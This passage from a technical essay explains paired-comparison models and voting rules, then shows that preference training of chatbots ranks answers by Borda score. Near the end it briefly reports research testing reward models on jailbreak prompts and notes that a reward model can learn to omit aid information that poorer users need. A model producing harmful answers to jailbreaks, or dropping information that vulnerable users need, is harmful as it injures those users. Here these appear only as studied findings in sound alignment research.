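Σ *W*(X)*u*(X) − Σ *n*(X, Y) ln(exp(*u*(X)) + exp(*u*(Y))),

where the first sum runs over the options and the second over the pairs. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which gives one equation per option:

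*W*(X) = Σ *n*(X, Y) σ(*u*(X) − *u*(Y)), summed over X's opponents Y.

The right-hand side is X's expected number of wins under the model against the opponents it faced. The fit therefore reproduces every option's total wins, though not necessarily its record against any particular opponent.

For a fixed schedule of comparisons, the fitted strengths depend on the results only through each option's total wins. If X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, reversing all three results would still leave each option with one win from those comparisons, so the fitted strengths would stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues show that if comparisons are independent given the strengths and total wins contain all the relevant information, the win probabilities must have the Bradley–Terry form. They also derive the model from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Of all the ways to assign win probabilities that reproduce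 the totals, Bradley–Terry has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the totals.

### When a finite fit exists

In 1957, Lester Ford proved that the equations have a finite solution if and only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The solution is then unique if the strengths are required to sum to zero. The 13 ballots meet this condition, since even A, which loses to D by 11–2, beats D on two ballots.

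The condition can fail in two ways. If D came first on every ballot, raising its strength would always make the data more probable, so no finite value would be best. If people compared A only with B and C only with D, the data could not determine how A ranks against C, because no comparison would connect the two pairs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a procedure that follows chains of wins to find which outcomes have a fitted probability of 0 or 1 and which have no determined probability. The remaining strengths can then be estimated as usual. Using this procedure is safer than running a fitting program until it reaches its iteration limit, which is often how people first notice such problems.

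There is no general formula for the solution, but a simple algorithm finds it. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, starts with any positive values of γ and repeatedly replaces each one:

new γ(X) = *W*(X) / Σ [*n*(X, Y)/(γ(X) + γ(Y))].

If every γ starts at 1, each denominator for the 13 ballots is 39/2, or 19.5. D's first new value is 22/19.5, or 1.13, and A's is 16/19.5, or 0.82. After about five rounds, the strengths no longer change at two decimal places, with D at 0.19, B at 0.12, C at −0.04 and A at −0.27.

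Zermelo had already used this update. Hunter showed that it belongs to a general class of algorithms that replace a difficult function with a simpler one. Here, the simpler function equals the log-likelihood at the current values and lies on or below it everywhere else, so maximising the simpler function can't lower the likelihood. Hunter used the same reasoning to derive algorithms for versions of the model that allow ties or a home advantage.

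The algorithm always reaches the solution when a finite one exists, but it can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives an equally simple update that reaches the same solution, typically many times faster. The algorithm affects only the computing time, so if two programs return different orders for the same data, at least one has stopped too early or is fitting a different model.

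### Balanced comparisons give the Borda ranking

Comparisons are balanced when every pair of options has been compared equally often, say *n* times. In that case, the fitted strengths put the options in the same order as their total wins. To see why, define

*g*(*x*) = *n* Σ σ(*x* − *u*(Y)),

where the sum now includes every option, even X itself. At *x* = *u*(X), the extra term is *n*σ(0), or *n*/2, so the equation for X becomes *g*(*u*(X)) = *W*(X) + *n*/2. Since σ always increases, *g* does too. X therefore has more wins than Y exactly when its strength is higher. With complete ballots, total wins are Borda scores, so the fitted order is the Borda ranking.

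In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with the corresponding result for reward models that can give each answer any score.

The proof uses the logistic curve to match observed and expected wins, but the rest of it requires only a curve that always increases. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) examines curves that can have flat stretches. With such a curve, two options with different strengths can have equal chances against each other, and the order of the strengths can carry less information than it seems to. The paper recommends ranking options by the sum of their fitted win probabilities instead of by strength.

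On the 13 ballots, the fitted order is DBCA, as the Borda scores of 22, 21, 19 and 16 require. But the fitted probabilities are a poor match for the pairwise votes:

| Pair | Share of ballots that prefer the first | Fitted chance for the first |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 54% | 40% |
| A–C | 54% | 44% |
| A–D | 15% | 39% |
| B–C | 62% | 54% |
| B–D | 54% | 48% |
| C–D | 62% | 44% |

The fitted model predicts that A wins 5 of its 13 comparisons with D, but A won only 2. Its predictions for A's wins against B and C are together too low by the same amount, so A's predicted total is still 16.

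Thirteen ballots are too few to make this misfit conclusive. A likelihood-ratio test against a model with a separate probability for each pair gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. The test also treats all 78 comparisons as independent, but the six from one ballot are not, because they can never form a cycle. Ten times as many voters in the same proportions would make the misfit unmistakable but leave the strengths unchanged.

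### Dropping one pair reverses first and last

Now suppose that nobody compares A with D, and all the other comparisons stay as they are. A has 14 wins out of 26 and D has 11 out of 26, while B and C keep their earlier totals. The fit becomes:

| Option | Strength with all pairs | Strength without A–D |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.27 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.19 | −0.27 |

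A and D have changed places, although no voter has changed their mind. The new fit gives A a 61 per cent chance of beating D, even though 11 of the 13 voters prefer D.

The reversal comes from how the model fills in missing comparisons. If every option has a strength, the odds of D against A must equal the odds of D against B multiplied by the odds of B against A. On the ballots, both of these are 6 to 7, so the route through B gives D odds of 0.73 against A. The route through C gives 5/8 × 6/7, or 0.54. Both routes put A ahead, but the direct vote gives D odds of 5.5. With all the comparisons included, the fitted odds are about 1.6, so D stays ahead. With only the two indirect routes, the fitted odds fall to 0.63, between the values those routes give.

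Every majority cycle in this profile includes D's win over A, so the other five majorities agree with a single order, ABCD. The fit without A–D matches all five, so it looks better than the original fit. An analyst who had only the remaining comparisons would see no sign of a problem.

When the model is correct, one of its main advantages is that it fills in missing comparisons, so a player's rating reflects the strength of their opponents. In the second fit, A and B tie on win rate at 54 per cent each, but the model ranks A higher because B's wins include some over the weak D. But when the odds do not multiply as the model assumes, the order depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

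This can also happen when a pair is compared much less often than the others. Suppose voters in the same proportions judge A–D 13 times, with the same 11–2 split, and every other pair 130 times. The fitted strengths are then about 0.11 for A and −0.19 for D, so A is still ahead. The order of A and D reverses when their pair has less than a third as many comparisons as each of the others.

Giving each pair equal total weight fixes this. In the example, counting each A–D comparison ten times, as if the result had been 110–20, would give every pair a weight of 130 and restore the Borda order and the original strengths. Hunter's algorithm works unchanged, because the win counts can be any non-negative weights.

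Reweighting gives the 13 votes on A–D as much influence as 130 votes on another pair, so one careless answer about A–D counts ten times as much as one about the other pair. Reweighting can't help if a pair has no comparisons. Someone must then either collect some or accept a result that rests on the model's assumptions.

Removing a few carefully chosen comparisons can also change the order. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top-ranked model in Chatbot Arena data by dropping 5 of 57,477 votes (*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*). They picked those votes for their effect, so the result shows more about how narrow the lead was than about how much ordinary gaps in the data matter.

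Dropping ties can unbalance data even when every pair meets equally often. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on the same mathematics questions, where one model beats another on a question if it answers correctly and the other does not. The paper notes that Bradley–Terry can rank models differently from average accuracy. This can happen when ties are dropped, because two models with similar abilities then have fewer comparisons left than two very different ones. Counting a tie as half a win for each model restores the balance, and the fitted order then matches the order of average accuracy.

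### What strengths mean without a single scale

Bradley–Terry follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959, which requires the relative chances of choosing X and Y to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If a person picks tea twice as often as coffee when offered only those two, tea must remain twice as likely as coffee when juice is added. The axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number γ and a person's chance of choosing it is its γ divided by the sum of the γs on the menu. For a menu of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

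The best-known counterexample to Luce's axiom involves near-copies. A traveller takes the car half the time and the red bus the other half. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the traveller should still take the car about half the time. Luce's axiom requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely, and the two buses are identical, so each option gets one-third. Chatbots also come in families of near-copies. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that Arena votes between related models are more one-sided than Bradley–Terry scores imply.

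Luce's axiom resembles Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it describes how people choose, whereas Arrow's condition restricts how a rule combines their choices. A procedure can assume Luce's axiom and still violate Arrow's condition. For example, fitting Bradley–Terry to the 13 ballots puts D first, but deleting A and refitting puts D last, as also happens under Borda.

No set of strengths can reproduce a cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, if X has at least an even chance against Y, and Y has at least an even chance against Z, then X's chance against Z must be at least as high as the larger of the two. With the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, each option wins one contest 2–1 and loses the other 2–1. Each gets three of its six pairwise votes, so the fit gives all three equal strengths and predicts an even contest for every pair, as it would if the voters had tossed coins. Fang, Han and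 colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain the limitation by counting parameters. With 100 options, the model has 99 free numbers to describe 4,950 pairwise probabilities.

A population can depart from the model even when everyone in it follows the model. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with the same odds, so they prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1. The other half are indifferent between all three. In the whole population, A beats B and B beats C 70 per cent of the time each, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time. The true figure is 74 per cent, because the odds multiply within each group but not after the two groups' probabilities are averaged.

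The strengths are also easy to misread when tastes are opposed. For the population split 60–40 between ABCD and DCBA, the fitted strengths are 0.31, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.31. Like the Mallows φ of 0.75, these values look like a sign of weak preferences, although every voter is certain. They reflect how the population divides and don't measure how much anyone cares.

Like a mixture of Mallows models, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can describe each group separately, but Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are hard to analyse. With a single model, it is safer to read an option's strength as a summary of its record against these opponents and among these voters than as a measure of its quality.

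### Plackett–Luce extends the model to rankings

The Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, applies Luce's axiom to whole ballots. The voter chooses a first option from the full list, with probabilities proportional to γ, then chooses the next from those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ballot DABC is therefore

γ(D)/(γ(A) + γ(B) + γ(C) + γ(D)) × γ(A)/(γ(A) + γ(B) + γ(C)) × γ(B)/(γ(B) + γ(C)).

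Under Plackett–Luce, each pair on a ballot follows Bradley–Terry with the same strengths, whatever other options the ballot contains. That makes it possible to combine rankings of different lengths. If ballots came from a Plackett–Luce model, fitting either model to enough of them would recover the same order.

For the 13 ballots, Hunter's version of the algorithm for rankings produces strengths of 0.29 for B, 0.17 for D, −0.12 for C and −0.35 for A. The resulting order is BDCA, whereas Borda's is DBCA.

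The difference comes from how much each position on a ballot matters. Losing a choice among four options is weaker evidence against an option than losing a choice between two, since three of the four must lose. When the strengths are nearly equal, fitting the model to four-option ballots is close to giving 11 points for first place, 9 for second, 6 for third and 0 for last. The step from third to last is three times as large as the step from first to second, whereas Borda's steps are all equal. With these points, B gets 101, D gets 94, C gets 76 and A gets 67. B is first on only one ballot but last on none, while D is last on two.

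The Plackett–Luce ranking also depends on the direction in which voters are assumed to choose. If they instead build their ballots from the bottom, repeatedly picking the worst remaining option by the same kind of rule, the fitted model gives DCBA, and B drops from first place to third. Reversing every ballot reverses the Borda ranking, but it doesn't always reverse the Plackett–Luce ranking. The Plackett–Luce order is therefore easier to defend when people really do choose their favourites first.

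Hunter fitted Plackett–Luce to the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, with 83 drivers and 36 races. Four other drivers were left out because they had finished last in every race they entered and so had no finite strengths. The fitted order did not fully match the order of average finishing places, which Hunter attributes largely to the strength of the opposition. That explanation works well for drivers who entered only some races, but not for Tony Stewart and Rusty Wallace, who both drove in all 36 and so faced the same fields. Stewart had a better average place than Wallace, 12.61 against 13.17, but a lower fitted strength, 1.83 against 2.06. This reversal must come from the extra weight that the model gives to differences near the bottom, though the difference in strength is small compared with the standard errors of about 1.05 that Hunter reports for each estimate.

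Plackett–Luce also differs from Mallows, although a Mallows ballot can be built by repeated choice too. At each step, a Mallows voter picks the best remaining option with weight 1, the second-best with weight φ, the third-best with weight φ², and so on. With three options in the order A, B, C and φ = 0.5, the first-choice weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A Plackett–Luce model with those γ values gives the same probabilities for first place.

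The models give different probabilities for the next choice. If the voter picks B first, A and C remain. Under Plackett–Luce they keep their weights of 1 and 0.25, so A comes next with probability 80 per cent. Under Mallows, C is now the second-best remaining option and its weight rises to 0.5, so A's probability is 67 per cent. Plackett–Luce gives each option a fixed strength, while Mallows considers only an option's place among those still available. On the 13 ballots, the most likely Mallows centre is the Kemeny ranking, BCDA, while the Plackett–Luce order reverses C and D, giving BDCA.

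## How far the rules can disagree and how often they do

Five named methods have now ranked the 13 ballots, and they give three different results:

| Method | Collective ranking | What decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | DBCA | Each option's total margin over all opponents |
| Bradley–Terry, balanced comparisons | DBCA | Each option's total wins |
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied | Which option wins each pair |
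| Kemeny–Young | BCDA | The total margin that a ranking overrides |
| Mallows, most likely centre | BCDA | The total distance from the ballots |

A, B and D each come first or joint first under at least one method.

### When methods must agree

Some of these agreements hold for every profile, and others need a condition:

- With only two options, all five methods follow the majority.
- Mallows and Kemeny–Young always agree on complete ballots, including on which rankings tie.
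- Bradley–Terry and Borda agree whenever comparisons are balanced.
- Copeland and Kemeny–Young agree when the majorities form a strict order, with no cycles or pairwise ties.
- With three options and no pairwise ties, Copeland and Kemeny–Young never put two options in opposite order, though Copeland may tie options that Kemeny–Young separates.

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young all agree under a stronger condition, which Le Caillec and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, X's share of the vote against Z must be at least as large as both X's share against Y and Y's share against Z. This means that when X beats Y, X does at least as well as Y against every third option, so X has the higher Borda score and the Borda ranking matches the majority order. The Bradley–Terry model places the same restriction on win probabilities, and votes that fit a Mallows model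 exactly also meet it.

Since the five methods reduce to three rules on balanced data, three columns are enough to compare their properties:

| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny–Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IIA | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement for rankings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Condorcet winner always first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet loser never first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
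| Independence of clones | No | No | No |
| Deleting the first or last option keeps the order of the rest | No | No | Yes |
| Easy to compute for long lists | Yes | Yes | No |

Kemeny–Young has the largest number of desirable properties, but the table doesn't show how much each property matters or how often a "No" affects a real result.

### Cycles, uneven margins and uneven comparisons

Three features of the data can make the methods produce different rankings. One is uneven comparisons, where some pairs are compared more often than others, which can make Bradley–Terry and Borda disagree. For example, leaving out the A–D votes swapped first and last place.

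Uneven margins can make Borda disagree with the other two rules even without a cycle. If every majority had the same margin, each option's total margin would be that margin times its Copeland score, so Borda and Copeland would give the same ranking. In the earlier example with three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, B's 5–0 win over C puts B first under Borda, although A is the Condorcet winner.

Copeland and Kemeny–Young disagree when majority preferences form a cycle, and if the margins are also uneven, Borda can differ from both. Saari and Merlin (2000), in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, give an example with only three options. Six voters rank the options XYZ, three YXZ, five YZX and five ZXY. X beats Y 11–8, Y beats Z 14–5, and Z beats X 10–9. Copeland ties all three options, Kemeny–Young overrides Z's one-vote win and returns XYZ, and Borda returns YXZ.

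Saari and Merlin describe Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young as different ways of correcting the same margins. The margins need no correction, and all three rules agree, if X's margin over Z always equals X's margin over Y plus Y's margin over Z. Such margins are called additive. Otherwise, Borda finds the closest additive margins, measured by squared differences. Copeland does the same after replacing every margin with a win or loss of equal size. Kemeny–Young makes the smallest total change that leaves no margin contradicting a single order, though some margins may become ties.

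The Borda repair splits each margin into an additive part and a cyclic part. The additive part is the difference between the two options' total margins, divided by the number of options. On the 13 ballots, the split is:

| Pair | Margin | Additive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| A–C | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| A–D | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| B–C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B–D | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
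| C–D | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

Each option's cyclic parts add up to zero, so they don't affect its Borda score, while Kemeny–Young uses the whole margin. The cyclic part is the larger one in every pair and accounts for 81 of the 102 units in the sum of squared margins. Leaving out so much of the profile from the Borda scores helps explain why the two rules disagree.

Saari and Merlin think this counts against Kemeny–Young. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same pairwise counts as two imaginary voters who each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, plus a third with the opposite preference on each pair. They argue that a rule whose ranking depends on the cyclic part is partly counting irrational voters who do not exist.

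This objection assumes that such a set of ballots should cancel out, which is plausible when the list of options is fixed but less convincing when it can change. For example, the four ballots ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC give every option the same Borda score. If D drops out, the scores become 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the ballots no longer cancel out. Saari and Merlin accept this and conclude that the Borda ranking of the full list deserves more trust than that of any part of it. Their advice works for an election with a fixed list of candidates, but it gives little guidance when new options keep arriving and no list is clearly the full one.

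### The limits on disagreement between Borda and Kemeny–Young

Saari and Merlin state two limits on how far Borda and Kemeny–Young can disagree. Borda always ranks the Kemeny winner above the Kemeny loser (the option in last place), and Kemeny–Young always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser. Both limits hold for the 13 ballots, where A is last under both rules. Borda ranks the Kemeny winner, B, above A, and Kemeny–Young ranks the Borda winner, D, above A.

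The limit on Borda has a short proof. If we cut a Kemeny ranking at any point and move the upper block below the lower one, only the pairs with one option in each block change order. The original ranking was optimal, so the upper block's combined margin over the lower block can't be negative. Margins between members of the same block cancel out, so the total margins of the options above any cut must add up to zero or more. In BCDA the total margins are 3, −1, 5 and −7, which gives running totals of 3, 2 and 7.

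Borda never ranks the Kemeny loser above the Kemeny winner. Cutting the Kemeny ranking just below its first option shows that the winner's Borda score is at least average, and cutting it just above the last option shows that the loser's is at most average. The two can tie, as they do when three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, but not when the Kemeny ranking is unique.

The limit on Kemeny–Young is true for three or four options but false for longer lists. Nurmi repeats it in a list of known results, and *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) restates it as a theorem, but nine ballots are enough to refute it. Suppose five voters rank six options EFGHIJ and four rank them HJIFEG:

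| Option | 5 × EFGHIJ | 4 × HJIFEG | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| E | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| F | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| I | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| J | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| G | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Five of the nine voters submitted the ranking EFGHIJ. Their preferences win every pairwise vote, so Kemeny–Young returns that ranking, with G directly above H. Borda, however, ranks H first and G last.

The last step in Saari and Merlin's proof seems to be the weak one. It takes several rankings that tie on the cyclic part of the margins and breaks the tie by the largest additive margin, which is between the Borda winner and the Borda loser. But Kemeny–Young adds up all the margins that a ranking overrides, so several smaller margins can together outweigh the largest.

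The condition on cuts still holds, but it allows a wide range of total margins. For any order of the options, and any total margins that sum to zero and have a positive running total at every cut, some profile has that order as its Kemeny ranking and nearly those total margins, up to scale. In one such profile, each option beats the next by about the running total at that point and beats every option further down by a tiny margin.

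So if the first option has a very high score and the last a very low one, the scores of the options between them can be in any order. The two rules can then agree on first and last place but rank the options in between in opposite orders. With ten options, 28 of the 45 pairs would be reversed.

Borda is still closer to Kemeny–Young than other rules that award points by position. Saari and Merlin prove that every such rule except Borda can produce any ranking alongside any Kemeny–Young ranking. Plurality voting, for example, can return the reverse of the Kemeny–Young ranking.

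Le Breton and Truchon, in *A Borda Measure for Social Choice Functions*, measure the difference by scores instead of positions. They divide the best Borda score among a rule's winners by the Borda winner's score, then take the lowest value this ratio can reach on any profile. For Kemeny–Young the ratio can't fall below one-half, because its winner scores at least the average, which is half the maximum possible score. On the 13 ballots the ratio is 21/22, or 95 per cent, so B is only slightly worse than D by Borda's standard.

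### Copeland against the other two

If no pairs are tied, Copeland and Kemeny–Young rank certain groups of candidates in the same order. The first group is the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider. The next is the Smith set of the remaining candidates, and so on.

Inside a layer, Copeland and Kemeny–Young can differ widely. Copeland ties all the options in a layer of three, and in a layer of four it always produces two tied pairs, one above the other. In the example with 13 ballots, all four options form a single layer. With these majorities, Kemeny–Young could return ABCD, BCDA, BDAC, CDAB or DABC, depending on the margins. Each option comes first in at least one of these rankings, even C and D, which Copeland ranks last. Saari and Merlin add that in larger layers the two rules' rankings need not be related at all.

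Two rules that satisfy the Condorcet property can still produce very different rankings when there is no Condorcet winner. Dodgson's rule ranks options by how few swaps of neighbours on the ballots would make them Condorcet winners. Nurmi cites a proof by Klamler that the Kemeny winner can come last in Dodgson's ranking.

Copeland and Borda can return exactly opposite rankings. Suppose P beats X, Y and Z by one vote each, those three form a cycle of one-vote majorities, and each of them beats Q by one vote. Q beats P by five votes. (Some set of ballots produces these margins, because all of them are odd.)

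| Option | Copeland score | Total margin (Borda) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −2 |
| X, Y and Z | 0 each | 0 each |
| Q | −2 | 2 |

P is first under Copeland and last under Borda, because its one heavy defeat outweighs its three narrow wins in the Borda score. This can't happen when the pairwise majorities form a strict order, because a Condorcet winner always has a higher Borda score than a Condorcet loser.

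A Copeland winner's Borda score is always at least a quarter of the maximum, though. The top Copeland score is never negative, so the winner beats or ties at least half its opponents, and it gets at least half the votes against each of those.

### How often they disagree

These limits describe the worst cases. Any estimate of how often the rules disagree depends mostly on the assumption made about where the ballots come from.

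Voting theorists often assume an impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to submit any ranking. With three options, a random ballot ranks A first or last two-thirds of the time, so A's margins over B and C have a correlation of 1/3. In a large electorate, these margins are close to normally distributed, and A beats both rivals with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4 per cent. Since B and C are each equally likely to do the same, there is a Condorcet winner in 91.2 per cent of elections. With four options, the figure falls to 82.5 per cent.

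The Condorcet efficiency of a rule is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule puts that option first. It is 100 per cent for Copeland and Kemeny–Young. For Borda, the same normal approximation gives 90.1 per cent with three options. Another standard assumption is that every way of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. A large electorate then has a Condorcet winner 15 times out of 16, and Borda's efficiency is 41/45, or 91.1 per cent.

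Complete rankings agree less often than winners do. For three options and a large impartial culture, the figures are:

| Rules compared | Same winner | Same complete ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and Kemeny–Young | 88% | 76% |
| Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young | 82% | 73% |

The second row is lower because Copeland returns a three-way tie whenever there is a cycle. These percentages do not improve as the electorate grows. Voters in an impartial culture are equally likely to prefer either candidate in any pair, so the pairwise margins remain small and random even with more voters.

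As the number of options grows, a larger share of the possible majority patterns contain cycles. Saari and Merlin count the possible combinations of pairwise majority results when no pair ties. With three options, six of the eight combinations form a ranking, meaning they contain no cycle. With four options, 24 of 64 do, and with five, only 120 of 1,024. The combinations are not equally likely in practice, because voters who share opinions produce consistent majorities far more often than these counts would imply.

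The rules usually disagree much less often under a Mallows model than in an impartial culture. Suppose 101 voters rank three options and φ is 0.5, so that each ballot orders any two neighbours in the central ranking correctly with probability two-thirds. The chance that a majority reverses such a pair is well below one in a thousand, and so is the chance that Borda does. All three rules return the central ranking in more than 99 per cent of elections, and adding voters makes disagreement even rarer. With few voters and a φ close to 1, the ballots are nearly random and the rules disagree about as often as in an impartial culture.

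When a population is split into factions, the rules can keep disagreeing however many people vote. A large electorate drawn at random from a population that divides like the 13 voters will almost certainly produce the same three different results. A researcher could therefore correctly calculate that the choice of rule matters in about a quarter of elections, almost never, or almost always.

An impartial culture describes most electorates poorly because people's opinions are rarely that evenly spread, so it works better as a stress test than as a forecast. A single Mallows model has the opposite problem, because it assumes the agreement among voters that makes the rules coincide. Neither kind of simulated ballot can show how often the rules disagree in practice.

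Real rankings contain cycles, even when experts judge the same performances. In 30 Olympic figure-skating competitions, the judges' rankings produced 19 majority cycles, involving as many as nine skaters, and the choice of rule noticeably changed the standings. Skating panels are small and rank many skaters, so one or two judges can decide the order of two skaters of similar ability. A larger panel would remove many of the cycles caused by such close calls, but not those caused by judges consistently valuing different things.

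## Which voting rule preference training applies

Annotators who compare chatbot answers can disagree, as skating judges do, because some make mistakes and some value different things. Either way, fitting a reward model to their choices applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that under standard conditions this rule is the Borda count.

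### Hidden context and the Borda count

The theorem concerns hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's data. The annotator's identity is usually hidden, because developers pool everyone's choices. If some annotators look for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, the criterion behind each choice is hidden too. The reward model learns only how often people chose each answer over each of the others.

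According to the theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores X above Y exactly when X has the higher Borda score. The theorem assumes that developers pick pairs of answers uniformly at random, have unlimited comparisons, and use a model that can give any answer any score. The proof is a version of the balanced-data argument for Bradley–Terry strengths. Penalising large scores keeps them finite when an answer wins every comparison, and doesn't change the order.

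Suppose the 13 voters are annotators and A, B, C and D are four answers to one prompt. The reward model gives D a score of 0.19, B 0.12, C −0.04 and A −0.27. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/*w*), where *w* is the weight of the penalty for moving away. If all four answers start out equally likely and *w* is 0.1, the trained model gives D 64 per cent of the time, B 29 per cent, C 6 per cent and A 1 per cent. D leads B by only one Borda point, but the model produces D more than twice as often as B. DPO aims for the same optimum, so the calculation also applies to it.

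*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that some chatbots feel like a "safe average" partly because the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable options. This is plausible, but safety training could produce the same blandness, and only an experiment could distinguish the two causes.

### Borda scores are not average satisfaction

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which the reward model ranks the wrong answer first by almost any standard. The Borda score here is the chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the list, with a half for drawing itself:

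| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Answer a beats both rivals 60–40 and has more than twice the average value of b, but b gets the highest reward because it beats c 90–10. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which five people's colour preferences follow the same pattern as the earlier profile of three ABC and two BCA ballots. The Borda winner in that profile is at least a compromise, whereas b is much harder to defend because it loses to a on both majority support and average value.

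Other examples are as much a problem for majority voting as for Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a United States aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. This helps most users slightly but badly harms the poorer ones.

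No voting rule can reliably fix this using comparisons alone. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone in two populations. In the first, answer b is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half. In the second, b is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the other half. Users split evenly between a and b in both populations, but b is better on average in the first and worse in the second. A method that uses only the choices has to treat both populations alike.

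Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own rankings. This limits the influence of anyone with extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but also stops a small group of fanatics from dominating. In a synthetic test, they used options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their number, while the others were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal probability, so every option's average value equalled its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, which climb to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drop to 0.45, although the average value keeps rising.

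They also trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested these models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7 per cent of the jailbreaks, and a model trained only on the helpfulness choices did so on 52.4 per cent. A model trained on the combined data did so on 25.1 per cent. This fits the theory, but any rule that pools the two criteria would have to compromise between them, so the experiment does not show that Borda is the cause.

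The proposed remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and rank answers by the bottom of that range. The best version cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent, but accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The method works because answers that people disagree about have a wide range, which a single score doesn't show.

### The answers people compare affect the ranking

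Developers usually sample answers from a language model rather than uniformly at random, and the model produces some answers far more often than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies how this affects DPO when people have different preferences.

Suppose the model produces answer X with probability *q*(X), and developers draw both answers in a pair independently. People then compare X and Y in proportion to *q*(X)*q*(Y). In the equation that sets the score *u*(X), the factor *q*(X) cancels, which leaves

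Σ *q*(Y) [share preferring X to Y − σ(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))] = 0,

where the sum runs over all the other answers. By the same argument as for balanced data, the reward model ranks answers by their chance of beating an answer drawn from the language model. The 13 annotators give these results:

| How often the model produces each answer | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 43% | 53% | 49% | 55% | DBCA |
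| A 10%, the others 30% each | 42% | 54% | 50% | 49% | BCDA |
| D 70%, the others 10% each | 27% | 53% | 57% | 52% | CBDA |
| B 90%, the others 3.3% each | 52% | 50% | 40% | 47% | ABDC |

Each answer comes first in one of the four rows, although the annotators' preferences are the same in all of them. When the model usually produces B, A wins, because A beats B by 7–6 and is rarely compared with D. Developers who want every pair to count equally can reweight the comparisons, as long as each pair has been compared at least once.

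Near-copies of an answer distort the ranking in the same way, and they are common when many answers come from one model. Suppose the list gains a second version of C that the annotators consider equally good. If each pair is compared equally often, B now beats both versions of C, while D loses to both. B's score becomes 29 and D's 27, so the reward model ranks B first.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. They prove that adding near-copies can substantially change the result of standard reward training, but not the result of their weighted version. In the example, giving each version of C half the usual weight puts D back in first place.

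The method relies on people being almost indifferent between the copies. If all 13 annotators prefer the original C to its copy, half weights are not enough. When half the votes are counted for an answer against itself, C gets 28.75 votes to D's 28.5 and comes first. This is a good reason to define near-copies by how similarly people value them rather than by how often they appear next to each other on ballots.

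### Linear reward models can reverse a unanimous preference

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward model can give any answer any score. In practice it must also score answthat nobody has voted on, so it relies on features, which are numbers that describe each answer. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes how differences between RLHF and ordinary voting affect the way theorems about voting carry over. Scoring answers from their features is one such difference, and it matters a great deal.

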